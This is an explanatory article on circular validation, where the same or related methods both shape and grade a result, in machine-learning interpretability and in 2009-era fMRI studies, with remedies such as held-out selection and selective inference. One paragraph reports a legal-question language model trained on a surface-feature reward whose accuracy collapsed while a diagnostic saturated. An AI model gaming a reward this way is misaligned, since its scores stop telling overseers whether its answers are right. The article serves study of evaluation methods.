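# Circular validation in interpretability: when related methods both shape a model and grade it

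## How a score can depend on the method that shaped the model

Circular validation means testing a claim with data or a method that already helped produce the thing being tested. In machine learning, the claim is often that a model has become more interpretable, meaning that a person can more easily work out how it arrives at its outputs. Researchers who want such a model sometimes use an explanation method while building it, either to choose the input features or to add a term to the training objective that rewards explanations of a certain kind. They then usually evaluate the model's interpretability with an explanation method too. If the two methods are the same or closely related, the score can rise even when the model is no easier to understand.

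Neuroscientists argued over a version of this error between 2006 and 2009, after studies had used the same scans to choose brain regions and to test them. Testing on new data largely corrects that version but helps less with the machine-learning one. Understanding why requires some knowledge of the explanation methods.

### What explanation methods compute

An explanation method takes a trained model, and usually one particular input, and returns something small enough for a person to inspect. For images and text, this is usually a saliency map, which gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much that part influenced the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) proposed a simple way to make one for an image classifier. The method computes the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel and gives high values to the pixels where a tiny change would move the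 class score most. The whole map takes a single backward pass through the network.

Plain gradient maps tend to be noisy, and several methods refine them. Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts at a baseline such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real image and accumulates the gradients along the way. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and on the baseline. *SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. The average looks cleaner, but each map is still computed the same way. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out that SmoothGrad therefore always inherits the underlying method's sensitivity to transformations of the input. Agreement between a gradient map and a SmoothGrad map is weak evidence that either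 is right.

Other methods perturb the input instead of computing gradients. Occlusion covers part of the input and records how much the output changes. SHAP also replaces parts of the input with reference values, and divides the change in output among those parts. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on many perturbed inputs.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's internal activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) regard this gap as the basic weakness of probing. A circuit is a subset of a network's components claimed to carry out a given behaviour. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe that most studies of circuits examine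 a single model. Researchers usually check a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with a neutral or substitute value and seeing what changes. Ablation can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes ablations that change nothing because redundant pathways compensate for the missing component.

Each method makes its own errors, and some of these have little to do with the model. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, on strings of twenty tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so an unbiased method should have given its top score to each of the twenty positions equally often. On strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient's distance from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT. For Integrated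 Gradients, the distances were 0.11 and 0.16. Both methods ran on the same models, so the difference must come from the methods.

### Faithfulness and how researchers score it

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. It is distinct from plausibility, which is agreement with what people would have highlighted. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models in which human annotators marked the supporting evidence, proposed two scores for faithfulness. Write f(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full input x. Then:

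comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted part)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(highlighted part only)

Suppose a classifier is 90 per cent confident that a film review is negative. Deleting the highlighted words lowers its confidence to 30 per cent, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.60. Keeping only the highlighted words lowers it to 85 per cent, which gives a sufficiency of 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, because together they mean that the prediction relied on the highlighted words and on little else.

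A higher sufficiency score is better in some papers and worse in others, so anyone comparing scores across papers has to check the formula first. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, subtract the drop from 1 so that higher is better, and the review above would score 0.95. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts 1 whenever the highlighted part alone leaves the predicted class unchanged, so higher is better there too.

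Both scores also depend on the model as much as on the explanation. Carton and colleagues held the explanation fixed, using words that people had marked, and varied the model. On five of six datasets, the same words were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests. In one dataset of Wikipedia comments, the model was so biased towards predicting "no attack", even on empty text, that highlighting nothing counted as a perfectly sufficient explanation of that prediction. Training can therefore change a faithfulness score without improving the explanation.

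A good score also doesn't guarantee that people understand the model better. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) ran experiments with 1,150 participants and found that no faithfulness score predicted when a saliency method would be useful to people in practice. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adopts a more demanding standard for language models' explanations of their own answers. Reading the explanation should make someone better at guessing how the model will answer a slightly changed question.

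### Select, train, grade

Circular validation in interpretability typically has three steps. First, a shaping method ranks candidates, which may be words, pixels, internal components or whole models, and the researcher keeps the highest-ranked. The researcher then trains a model on those candidates. Finally, a grading method scores the trained model's explanations. In a common variant, the shaping method is part of the training objective, so it influences the model at every update and there is no separate selection step.

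The shaping and grading steps can share data. The chance fluctuations that helped a candidate get selected are then still present during grading, so the candidate scores well again. This non-independence ties the result to the selection criterion even when there is no real effect. Held-out selection removes it by choosing candidates on one part of the data and measuring them on another.

The method that shapes a model and the method that grades it can have an error in common, called a shared artefact. For example, a gradient method might give high scores to the beginning of a text whatever the text contains. A researcher who uses it to select words will select early ones. The same method will again give early words high scores on a new set of texts, so testing on new texts does not expose the error.

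Training and grading can also share labels. For example, annotators outline the object in each photograph, the training objective pushes the saliency map inside the outline, and the final score is the share of the map that falls inside outlines from the same source. If the outlines leave out evidence that the model properly uses, both training and grading wrongly penalize saliency on that evidence. Testing on new photographs with new outlines does not fix this if the annotators follow the same instructions.

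### An illustration with 1,000 candidates

Some invented numbers show how much each kind of sharing can matter. They are an illustration and describe no real method. A researcher has 1,000 candidates, and the shaping method gives each a score

S = Q + A + e

where Q is the candidate's true quality, A is the artefact of the method (how far its characteristic errors push this candidate up or down) and e is sampling noise from the particular data. The three are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and variance 1. The researcher keeps the top 10.

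Variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance 3 and a standard deviation of √3, about 1.73. The top 1 per cent of a normal distribution averages about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the ten winners average 2.67 × 1.73 ≈ 4.62. The share of this that is quality equals the covariance of Q with S divided by the variance of S, which is 1/3, so quality contributes 1.54. A and e also contribute 1.54 each. The ten winners' score on a second grading depends on which of these parts are present again.

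| Second grading of the ten winners | Arithmetic | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, same data | 1.54 + 1.54 + 1.54 | 4.6 |
| Same method, new data | 1.54 + 1.54 | 3.1 |
| Related method (artefacts correlate 0.5), new data | 1.54 + 0.5 × 1.54 | 2.3 |
| Method with an independent artefact, new data | 1.54 | 1.5 |

Grading on held-out examples, as textbooks advise, removes the noise from a score but not the artefact. A researcher who does this still reports 3.1 when the true quality is 1.5, and collecting more held-out examples only makes the estimate of 3.1 more precise. Grading with a related method removes part of the excess. Only a method whose errors are unrelated to those of the first recovers the true quality.

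Selection did improve quality. The ten winners are 1.5 standard deviations better than the average candidate, compared with 2.7 if the researcher had been able to select on Q directly. But their scores overstate their quality, by an amount that depends on the assumptions. If the artefact has a variance of 4 instead of 1, the winners score 6.5 at selection and 5.4 on new data with the same method, while their true quality is 1.1. Assuming a normal distribution is also optimistic. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sets out results on selecting by an imperfect measure, where the outcome depends on extreme values. If extreme errors in the measure are more likely than extremes of true quality, harder selection can stop helping, or even lower the expected quality of the candidates it picks.

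A recent experiment roughly matches the pattern in the table. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added misleading cues, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually appeared with one type of garment. In some runs they trained the network to keep its plain-gradient saliency on the garment, then graded it with six methods. The share of saliency on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. The gains looked similar under the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, but were weaker and less consistent under Occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

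The network's behaviour suggests that there was little real change for Occlusion, LIME and SHAP to detect. When the cues no longer went with the garment type, accuracy under this training was at most 1.6 points higher on average than without it. Training on images with the background masked out gained up to 4.8 points, though it improved the saliency maps less. Both accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of the training term by accuracy on the same test images used to calculate them.

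Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, rated four common families of interpretability method, including probes, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None clearly met all three criteria. Because researchers cannot count on finding an error-free method to grade a model, they have to look for one whose errors differ from those of the method that shaped it.

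### Why training differs from selection

The illustration covers selection, which leaves the candidates unchanged, so no winner can be better than the best candidate in the pool. Training changes the model until the score rises. An increase in A raises the score as much as an equal increase in Q, so the improvement will tend to come from whichever is easier to increase. The division into thirds no longer holds, and quality may account for nearly all of the gain or nearly none of it.

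A severe example comes from outside interpretability. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions with a reward based only on surface features of its answers. Accuracy fell on all sixteen tasks, to zero on nine of them. The researchers had also designed a separate diagnostic for over-reliance on surface features. Before training, its scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 across both right and wrong answers. After training, almost every answer scored close to 0.99 and almost every answer was wrong, so the diagnostic no longer distinguished between answers. *Better Call Reward* concludes that such a diagnostic has to be "structurally independent" of the measure used in training.

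But this kind of training can also make a model more interpretable, and probably sometimes does. Madsen and colleagues point out that a gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, whereas people usually want to know what would happen if a word or an object were absent. The two agree only where the model is close to linear, and ordinary training does not encourage this. Training that made the model more nearly linear would make its gradient maps more accurate, so they would deserve a better score. Similarly, a model trained only on complete inputs may respond erratically when a word is deleted, while a model trained on masked text has learned to handle missing words, which makes deletion a fair test. Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, on this principle, and in their experiments the interpretability scores improved as they used more computing power for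 training. Some of those scores, such as how well the model predicts human-labelled concepts, track what the training rewarded, so they may not be independent of the training either.

A higher score after such training is therefore ambiguous, but not necessarily wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues say their results are not a general argument against training on explanations, which they think can be useful when the annotations reflect the real causes in the data.

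In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain tumour classifier to keep its heatmaps consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that works on a late layer of the network, and used the same method to make the maps for grading. The share of the heatmap inside the tumour rose from 11 to 18 per cent, although the training did not use tumour outlines. Three tests of faithfulness gave conflicting results. The new model scored better than the old one when the image was restored in order of importance (0.78 against 0.73, higher being better), but worse when pixels were deleted in that order (0.41 against 0.36, lower being better). Both models scored 0.57 when whole regions were removed. The heatmaps moved towards the tumour,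 but it is still unclear whether the classifier relies on the tumour any more than before.

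## Brain-imaging studies that chose and tested regions on the same scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in the oxygen content of the blood. The scanner measures the brain in voxels, small cubes a few millimetres across, and produces a new image every two or three seconds. One image typically holds between 40,000 and 500,000 voxels (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009, *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*). For each voxel, researchers compute a contrast, the difference in its activity between two tasks, such as reading words and looking at patterns. They then choose a set of voxels, called a region of interest, and report a single figure for it, such as its average response to faces or the correlation across subjects between its activity and a personality score. Some researchers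 choose the region by anatomy. Others choose the voxels that showed the effect they were looking for, and if they then measure that effect on the same scans, the figure tends to be too high.

### Choosing voxels before splitting the data

The error can remain even after what looks like a proper test. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues analysed scans of people looking at pictures of objects. The subjects judged whether the object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The researchers asked whether activity patterns in inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects, contained information about the object's category and about the task.

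Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the scanning runs to select voxels, keeping every one whose activity differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then split the runs, training a simple classifier on the odd ones and testing it on the even ones. The classifier compared each test pattern with the average training patterns for two conditions and picked the more similar, so guessing would be right half the time. They repeated the procedure on randomly generated numbers, then repeated both analyses with voxels chosen independently of the test runs.

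| What the classifier had to decode | Voxels chosen on all runs | Voxels chosen independently of the test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Object category, real scans | above 90% | about 75% |
| Task, real scans | above 90% | chance |
| Category or task, random numbers | equivalent to the real scans | chance |

Selecting voxels on all the runs had favoured those whose noise happened to vary with the conditions in the same way in the odd and even runs. The classifier learned that accidental pattern from the odd runs and then used it to classify the even runs. The original accuracies gave no way to tell object category, which the area does encode, from the task, for which no evidence remained. The same thing could happen with a probe on a neural network if a researcher picked the most informative units using the whole dataset before dividing it into training and test examples.

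Few neuroscientists would test a classifier on its own training data, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no published example. With 100 voxels and 100 activity patterns, a linear classifier can in general separate any two conditions perfectly, even if the patterns are pure noise, so a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that the patterns differ between conditions. Choosing voxels is a coarse kind of training, because a linear classifier gives each voxel a weight and selection gives each one a weight of 0 or 1, so it also requires separate test data.

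### A real region with a false difference

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also simulated data that contained a truly active region, rather than only random numbers. They built an artificial brain of 30 × 30 × 20 voxels with an active block of 100 voxels in the middle. The block responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C and D. After adding noise, they searched the whole volume for voxels that were more active in A than in D, using a threshold that limited the chance of finding any false cluster to 5 per cent.

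The search found the right region. They had set the true difference between A and B to zero. When they tested for a difference within that region, using the same data, the result was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, where a correct test would average about 5. At p < 0.01, it was significant in 9, where a correct test would average 1.

The false difference comes from voxels at the edge of the region. If noise raises a voxel's reading in condition A, the voxel is more likely to pass the A − D threshold, so noise in the selected region is biased upward in A but not in B. A stricter correction for the number of voxels doesn't solve this, because it limits the risk of finding a region where there is none but doesn't ensure that the region's outline is accurate. Still, Kriegeskorte and colleagues expected the distortion to be milder here than in the decoding experiment, since a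 region of adjacent voxels can't fit noise as freely as a scattered set.

To see how common the practice was, they read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42 per cent) they found at least one analysis of this kind, and 20 more gave too little detail to tell. A paper counted even if its main claim did not depend on the affected analysis, and they could not measure the distortions, many of which could be small, so they did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong. They did worry that circularity, which they called "the error that beautifies results", makes papers more attractive to authors, reviewers and editors, because selection makes results look more like the hypothesis.

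### The puzzlingly high correlations

Vul and colleagues started from published correlations that looked too high. In one study of social rejection with 13 subjects, distress correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the brain. Another study reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response of one small area to angry speech.

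These values are surprising because noisy measurements weaken correlations. If two traits have a true correlation r, and their measures have reliabilities R₁ and R₂ (roughly, how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated), then the expected correlation between the measures is

r × √(R₁ × R₂)

Vul and colleagues put the reliability of personality questionnaires at 0.8 or less and that of fMRI measures at about 0.7. Even a perfect true correlation should then appear as √(0.8 × 0.7), which they gave as 0.74. They collected 274 significant correlations between brain activity and traits from 55 articles, and many were above this value.

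They then asked the researchers how they had obtained the numbers and got details for 53 of the 55 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had computed a correlation across subjects for each voxel, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. These 28 articles supplied most of the correlations that had looked too high. In the final count, Vul, Harris and colleagues attributed 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 to this kind of analysis (*Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”*, 2009).

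Vul and colleagues tested the procedure on 1,000 simulated experiments, each with 10 subjects, 10,000 voxels of pure noise and a random behavioural score, so there was no real correlation to find. With so few subjects, a voxel needs a correlation of more than about 0.7 to pass a threshold of p < 0.01, and among 10,000 voxels dozens will do so by chance. Averaging those voxels raises the correlation further, because it cancels the noise they don't share and keeps the chance match with the score that got them selected. The resulting scatter plots looked convincing, with no outliers.

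Vul and colleagues made the same point with the stock market. They compared the temperature at a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, over ten trading days in late 2008 with all 3,315 stocks on the New York exchange, and averaged only the stocks whose correlation with it passed a high threshold. The average value of those stocks correlated with the temperature at −0.87. Nobody should expect the relationship to hold the following week.

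Selection can also create an apparent difference between groups. One study in their sample reported that jealousy correlated with activity in the insula at 0.88 in men but −0.03 in women, and with activity in part of the temporal lobe at 0.88 in women but −0.07 in men. The researchers had chosen the insula site for its correlation with jealousy in men and the temporal site for its correlation in women, so each high value came from the group used to select the site. Noise alone could have produced what looks like strong evidence that men and women process jealousy differently.

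### The replies

The defenders mainly argued that Vul and colleagues had mistaken a description for a second test. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that a whole-brain regression involves only one inference. The researcher tests every voxel against a threshold corrected for the number of tests, and the voxels that pass are the finding. The correlation reported afterwards describes those voxels and adds no further evidence. In Lieberman's view, brain imagers ask where an effect is, not how large it is on average. Interviewed by Lehrer for *In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*, he gave the example of grades in psychology and sociology. It would be a gross error to pick only the students who did better in psychology and then conclude that psychology is easier. But it is legitimate to ask at which colleges psychology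 grades are higher, and to describe the grades at the colleges where the difference is significant.

Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, made the statistical case for this. A valid correction can limit to 5 per cent the chance that even one noise voxel passes. The voxels that survive it are almost certainly real, so examples built on pure noise don't apply to them. Nichols and Poline also thought readers should know how to interpret the reported correlations, which are the highest of perhaps 100,000. Geneticists routinely publish plots of uncorrected results from searches of similar size, and nobody asks them to stop. Slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health contain a similar criticism, that Vul and colleagues failed to distinguish problems with an effect's strength from problems with its significance.

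Critics also disputed the ceiling of 0.74. Lieberman pointed out that reliability varies from study to study, and that the questionnaire in the rejection study was far more reliable than average. Nichols and Poline objected that the formula applies to the true correlation in a population, whereas correlations in small samples scatter widely around it. They considered a sample correlation of 0.9 from 25 subjects entirely consistent with a true value of 0.7. But their approximation works poorly near 1, and the more accurate Fisher transformation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.78 to 0.96, which excludes 0.7. With 12 subjects, the size of many of the studies, the interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.97 and does include it. Poldrack and Mumford reanalysed an existing dataset and found correlations above 0.8 even in a region chosen independently of the data, so a high correlation does not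 prove that an analysis was circular.

Vul and colleagues conceded that sample correlations can exceed 0.74 by chance, since their only absolute limit is 1. They wrote that 0.74 was the value to expect under the implausible assumption that the true relationship was perfect. But the many higher correlations in the literature still need an explanation.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the published correlations were inflated but attributed most of the inflation to small samples. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4 and a researcher tests ten regions, all defined in advance by anatomy, in 20 people. Correcting for ten tests requires each to reach p < 0.005. A sample correlation must then be at least 0.6 to be significant, so every significant result overstates the true correlation by half or more. In Yarkoni's simulation, the significant correlations averaged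 0.69, and only 13 per cent of the tests reached significance. At p < 0.001, a common threshold for searching the whole brain, significant correlations averaged 0.73 when the true correlation was 0.3.

Correlations in published studies show a similar drop as samples grow. Yarkoni cited a study of 14 subjects that found correlations of −0.63 to −0.84 between a personality trait and activity in the anterior cingulate. A second study of the same relationship, with 53 subjects, found a correlation of −0.28.

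This is less of a rival explanation than Yarkoni suggested. Reporting only the regions that reach significance also selects results using the same data that supply the estimate. This selection happens later, when the researcher decides which results to write up, so choosing the regions properly doesn't prevent it. Vul and colleagues compared both problems to a file drawer in which researchers leave their unsuccessful results. A whole-brain search leaves far more results unreported because it tests so many voxels, and small samples make the reported ones more extreme.

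### What the dispute settled

Lieberman and colleagues simulated studies of 10 to 20 subjects and found that noise rarely produces a correlation of 0.8 in studies of 18 subjects, the average in the literature Vul and colleagues had surveyed. Vul and colleagues accepted the simulation but disputed its relevance, because the studies that had reported correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 subjects and none had more than 16.

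They also did not accept that researchers had treated the correlations only as descriptions. In 2005, for example, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute compared a brain measure with a questionnaire as predictors of how accurately people sense their own bodies. They wrote that the brain measure accounted for "nearly five times the variance", 74 per cent against 16. That comparison makes sense only if both numbers estimate the size of an effect, but the 74 per cent came from a correlation in voxels chosen because they showed that correlation, while the 16 per cent came from an ordinary correlation.

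The two sides also disagreed about how inflated the circular correlations were. Lieberman and colleagues called the difference between the average circular and independent correlations in the survey, about 0.12, modest. They also argued that the independent values were too low, because choosing a region by its average response tends to pick voxels that vary little between people. Vul and colleagues tested this by comparing regions chosen by average response with regions chosen by anatomy, where the problem can't arise, and found no difference. They also rejected 0.12 as a measure of the inflation, because journals favour significant results and so the published independent correlations are probably too high as well.

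Reanalysing the same data both ways is a better measure, but at the time Vul and colleagues knew of only one case. Poldrack and Mumford had found that a circular correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 when they selected regions and measured the correlation on different runs. Vul and colleagues called this an overestimate by at least a factor of two. That is right for the share of variance explained, which fell from 66 to 31 per cent, but the correlation was only about 45 per cent too high. One dataset is little evidence about the rest of the literature, but the remaining correlation was substantial.

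After about a year, five participants from different sides, Kriegeskorte, Lindquist, Nichols, Poldrack and Vul, wrote down what they could agree on in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size and that no inference should rest on them. They thought slight distortions were common and severe errors less so. They could not agree on whether researchers should ever publish the circular figures, even with a warning. Nichols believed that the practice caused very few false positives, and that the real danger was failing to correct properly for the number of voxels searched.

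A properly corrected search can therefore establish that an effect exists, as the defenders argued, although its reported size is still too high, as their critics argued. The correction depends on using the right threshold, and some researchers had used the wrong one. The study of social rejection required clusters of at least 10 voxels, each at p < 0.005, and reported a false-positive rate of less than one in a million per voxel. Vul and colleagues ran its settings through a standard program and found that pure noise would produce such a cluster almost every time. The study would have needed clusters of at least 41 voxels. They traced the mistake to researchers applying a table for single flat slices to whole volumes, and said that most of the literature was free of it.

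The problem did not surprise statisticians. Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called it a type of selection bias, neither new nor unique to fMRI. The earliest case Vul and colleagues found was from 1950, when Edward Cureton chose the questions for a psychological test by how well they predicted an outcome and then measured the test's validity on the same people. The validity came out high even though the outcome data were random, and Cureton gave "Baloney!" as the proper interpretation of such figures.

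### Effect sizes in larger samples

Larger datasets support the view that the early correlations were far too high. In 2017, *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* compared two simulated brains, one in which a trait correlated strongly with activity in a few places and one in which it correlated weakly with activity almost everywhere. Data from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of scans, looked much more like the second. In that simulation, studies of 20 to 30 people had very little power, poorly reflected the effects in the full sample, and produced results that varied widely when repeated.

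Weak effects spread over much of the brain would explain why small studies so often reported one strong, precisely located correlation. A small study would detect only the few voxels where noise had pushed the correlation over the threshold, so the effect would look stronger and more localized than it is.

*Brain activation during social cognition predicts everyday perspective-taking* found correlations of 0.20 to 0.28 between activity in regions linked to social cognition or empathy and scores on related questionnaires or tasks. These are only the correlations that reached significance, so even these may be a little high. The reported p-values imply a sample of about 120 people. *The functional neurobiology of negative affective traits* trained a model to predict such traits from activity across the whole brain and tested it on different people. Deleting any single region or network from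 the model lowered the correlation between predicted and actual scores by at most 0.03. Five activity patterns that earlier theories had singled out did not predict the traits.

### Selecting on one part and measuring on another

The standard remedy is held-out selection, which Vul and colleagues proposed for the studies they had criticized. If each subject has four runs of a social-exclusion task and four of a neutral one, researchers can use two of each to find the voxels whose activity correlates with distress, and the other two of each to measure the correlation. Most laboratories keep their scans, so they could correct old results without scanning anyone again.

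The part of the data used to choose regions must not share noise with the part used to test them. Noise in fMRI persists from one image to the next, so putting odd-numbered images in one part and even-numbered images in the other would leave nearly the same noise in both. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend dividing the data by whole runs.

Separate runs from the same people are enough for claims about those people. Claims about people in general need independent subjects, because someone with an unusually strong response will show it in both the selection runs and the test runs. All five contributors to the joint answers by Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues agreed on this requirement. The counterpart for neural networks is probably a separately trained model. Testing one trained network on new images can show that a finding was not an accident of the original images, but not that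 it would hold if someone trained the network again.

Researchers with few subjects can use cross-validation, which repeats the split so that each subject is used for testing once. They have to select the voxels again for each split. If they choose the voxels once using all the subjects and cross-validate only the later steps, every test set has already influenced the choice, as in the experiment with random numbers. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* describes a correct version. For each subject, the researchers found the cluster of voxels that tracked the quantity of interest in all the other subjects, then measured that cluster in the subject they had left out, so the cluster's outline differed slightly from one subject to the next.

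Held-out data can also expose spurious effects. *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* searched half of a dataset for brain areas whose volume correlated with political views. One finding was a negative correlation between social ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate, which the researchers registered as a prediction before opening the second half. The correlation did not replicate in the second half or in the two halves combined.

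### Why orthogonal contrasts are not enough

Researchers don't need to split the data if the selection can't influence the result, as when they choose a region by anatomy. Many thought the same was true if they selected on one contrast and tested a different, "orthogonal" one. For example, they might select voxels that respond strongly to A and B together (A + B), then test whether those voxels respond more to A than to B (A − B). These contrasts have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and they are orthogonal because the products of their paired weights add up to zero (1 − 1 = 0).

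But it is the noise in the two estimates that has to be independent, and this depends on the experiment's design. For an ordinary least-squares analysis, Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the condition

c_selectᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ c_test = 0

where c_select and c_test are the two sets of weights and X is the design matrix, which records which condition was present at each moment. In the simplest case, with n_A separate measurements of A and n_B of B, the left-hand side is 1/n_A − 1/n_B. It is zero only if the two numbers are equal. With 40 measurements of A and 10 of B, it is 0.025 − 0.1 = −0.075. The estimate for B is noisier, so voxels that pass the A + B threshold by luck mostly owe it to upward noise in B, and the later test is biased towards finding that B is stronger.

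A balanced design removes this bias but not a smaller one that comes from noise persisting over time. If the matrix S describes how the noise at different moments mixes, the full condition is

c_selectᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ S Sᵀ X (XᵀX)⁻¹ c_test = 0

Researchers can check either condition before collecting data. Experiments that sort trials by the subject's behaviour, such as correct and incorrect answers, will usually fail the check, because subjects rarely produce equal numbers of each.

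### The cost, and what new scans leave in place

Vul and colleagues thought held-out selection wastes less data than it appears to, though waste is the usual objection to it. Halving each person's scans makes the measurement of that person noisier by a factor of √2 but leaves the number of people unchanged, and the number of people matters more for a correlation. The second half also needs only one test instead of thousands, so it doesn't need a severe threshold. Nichols was less convinced. He thought researchers lacked the money and time to run every experiment twice, once to locate an effect and once to measure it, and should decide which of the two they wanted to do.

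Kriegeskorte and colleagues hold that arriving at a specific hypothesis to test requires setting aside some data for selection. A researcher who can't spare that data can instead accept a higher risk of false positives, for instance by using a threshold of p < 0.1. The risk is then known, whereas a circular analysis raises it by an unknown amount.

Choosing regions on one set of scans and testing them on another does not remove artefacts that both sets share. Vul and colleagues mention that anxious people may breathe faster or drink more coffee, both of which affect the blood signal that fMRI measures. A correlation between anxiety and brain activity that arose this way would appear in the selection runs, the test runs and a new group of subjects. This was a side issue in the 2009 dispute, because the correlations were high mainly through chance.

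### Correcting for the selection

The other option in 2009 was to use the same data twice and calculate how far the selection had distorted the result. Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of nobody who had done this for brain scans and wrote that the methods "have yet to be developed". Statisticians have since developed general methods of this kind, mainly called selective inference and data thinning.

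Selective inference changes the question that a test asks. Suppose that a voxel's result Z is its true effect plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that a researcher reports only voxels with Z above 3. One voxel has Z = 3.2. If there were no effect, the chance of a value that high would be 0.0007, which looks like strong evidence. But the researcher would never have reported a voxel below 3, so the relevant chance is that of exceeding 3.2 given that the voxel has already exceeded 3:

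P(Z > 3.2) / P(Z > 3) = 0.00069 / 0.00135 ≈ 0.51

Half of the reported voxels with no real effect would score at least this high, so the result is not evidence of a real effect. A voxel with Z = 4.5 has a corrected p-value of about 0.003, which is still convincing.

The same calculation corrects the size of the effect. The corrected value is the true effect for which half of the reported results would fall above the observed value and half below. It is roughly zero for an observed Z of 3.2 and about 4.4 for an observed Z of 4.5. Inflation is therefore worst for results that barely passed the threshold and almost disappears for strong ones, so a single correction such as 0.12 could not have fitted the whole literature.

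The researcher has to describe the selection exactly, which is easy for a fixed threshold but hard when someone chose the region after trying several thresholds and looking at the maps.

Data thinning avoids this bias by splitting each measurement instead of the dataset. Suppose a measurement X has true value μ and normally distributed noise of known variance σ². The researcher generates independent artificial noise W with the same variance and forms two new measurements, X + W and X − W. Both have mean μ. Their covariance is the variance of X minus the variance of W, which is σ² − σ² = 0, and because the variables are normal, this makes them independent. The researcher can search the first in any way and measure the effect on the second. Each has twice the variance of X, just as an estimate from half a dataset has twice the variance of one from the whole, but data thinning works even with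 a single measurement. The method requires knowing σ². If the researcher underestimates it, the two new measurements still share some noise and part of the bias returns.

Selective inference can also apply to saliency maps. Suppose a map highlights a patch of a medical scan, and a doctor wants to know whether the patch is brighter than the tissue around it. An ordinary test would be circular, because the method picked the patch using the same pixels. The corrected test considers only scans for which the map would highlight the same patch, and calculates how often noise alone would make the patch stand out this much. This calculation is feasible for many networks. In networks built from the common ReLU units, which output either their input or zero, the gradient of a class score changes only at certain boundaries between possible images. A computer can therefore follow a line of slightly altered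 scans and record where the highlighted patch stays the same. The rest is the calculation above, with several cut-offs instead of one.

A small p-value from this test would show that the patch differs from its surroundings, but not that the network used it. A method that highlighted bright patches regardless of what the network computed would also do well on any scan with a patch bright enough to stand out from the noise.

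## Separate scans for finding a brain region

Held-out selection divides the data from one experiment. Many neuroscientists instead run a separate short scan, called a functional localizer, just to find the region they want to study.

The best-known example is the scan used to find the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more to faces than to other objects. A subject looks at pictures of faces and of objects in the scanner for a few minutes. The researcher compares the two responses in each voxel of the fusiform gyrus, the fold where the area lies, and marks the connected voxels whose difference passes a preset threshold. The same subject then does the main experiment, which might compare upright with inverted faces. The researcher averages the new responses over the marked voxels and tests only that average.

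### The case for localizers

In *Divide and conquer*, Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) defended the method partly on anatomical grounds. Brains differ in shape, and aligning them to a standard template doesn't bring the same functional area to the same coordinates in everyone. A region drawn from a group average therefore includes neighbouring tissue in some subjects. In one comparison, the face area responded more strongly to faces when researchers located it in each person than when they used the group average. Both versions used separate data for drawing the region and measuring it, so circularity does not explain the difference.

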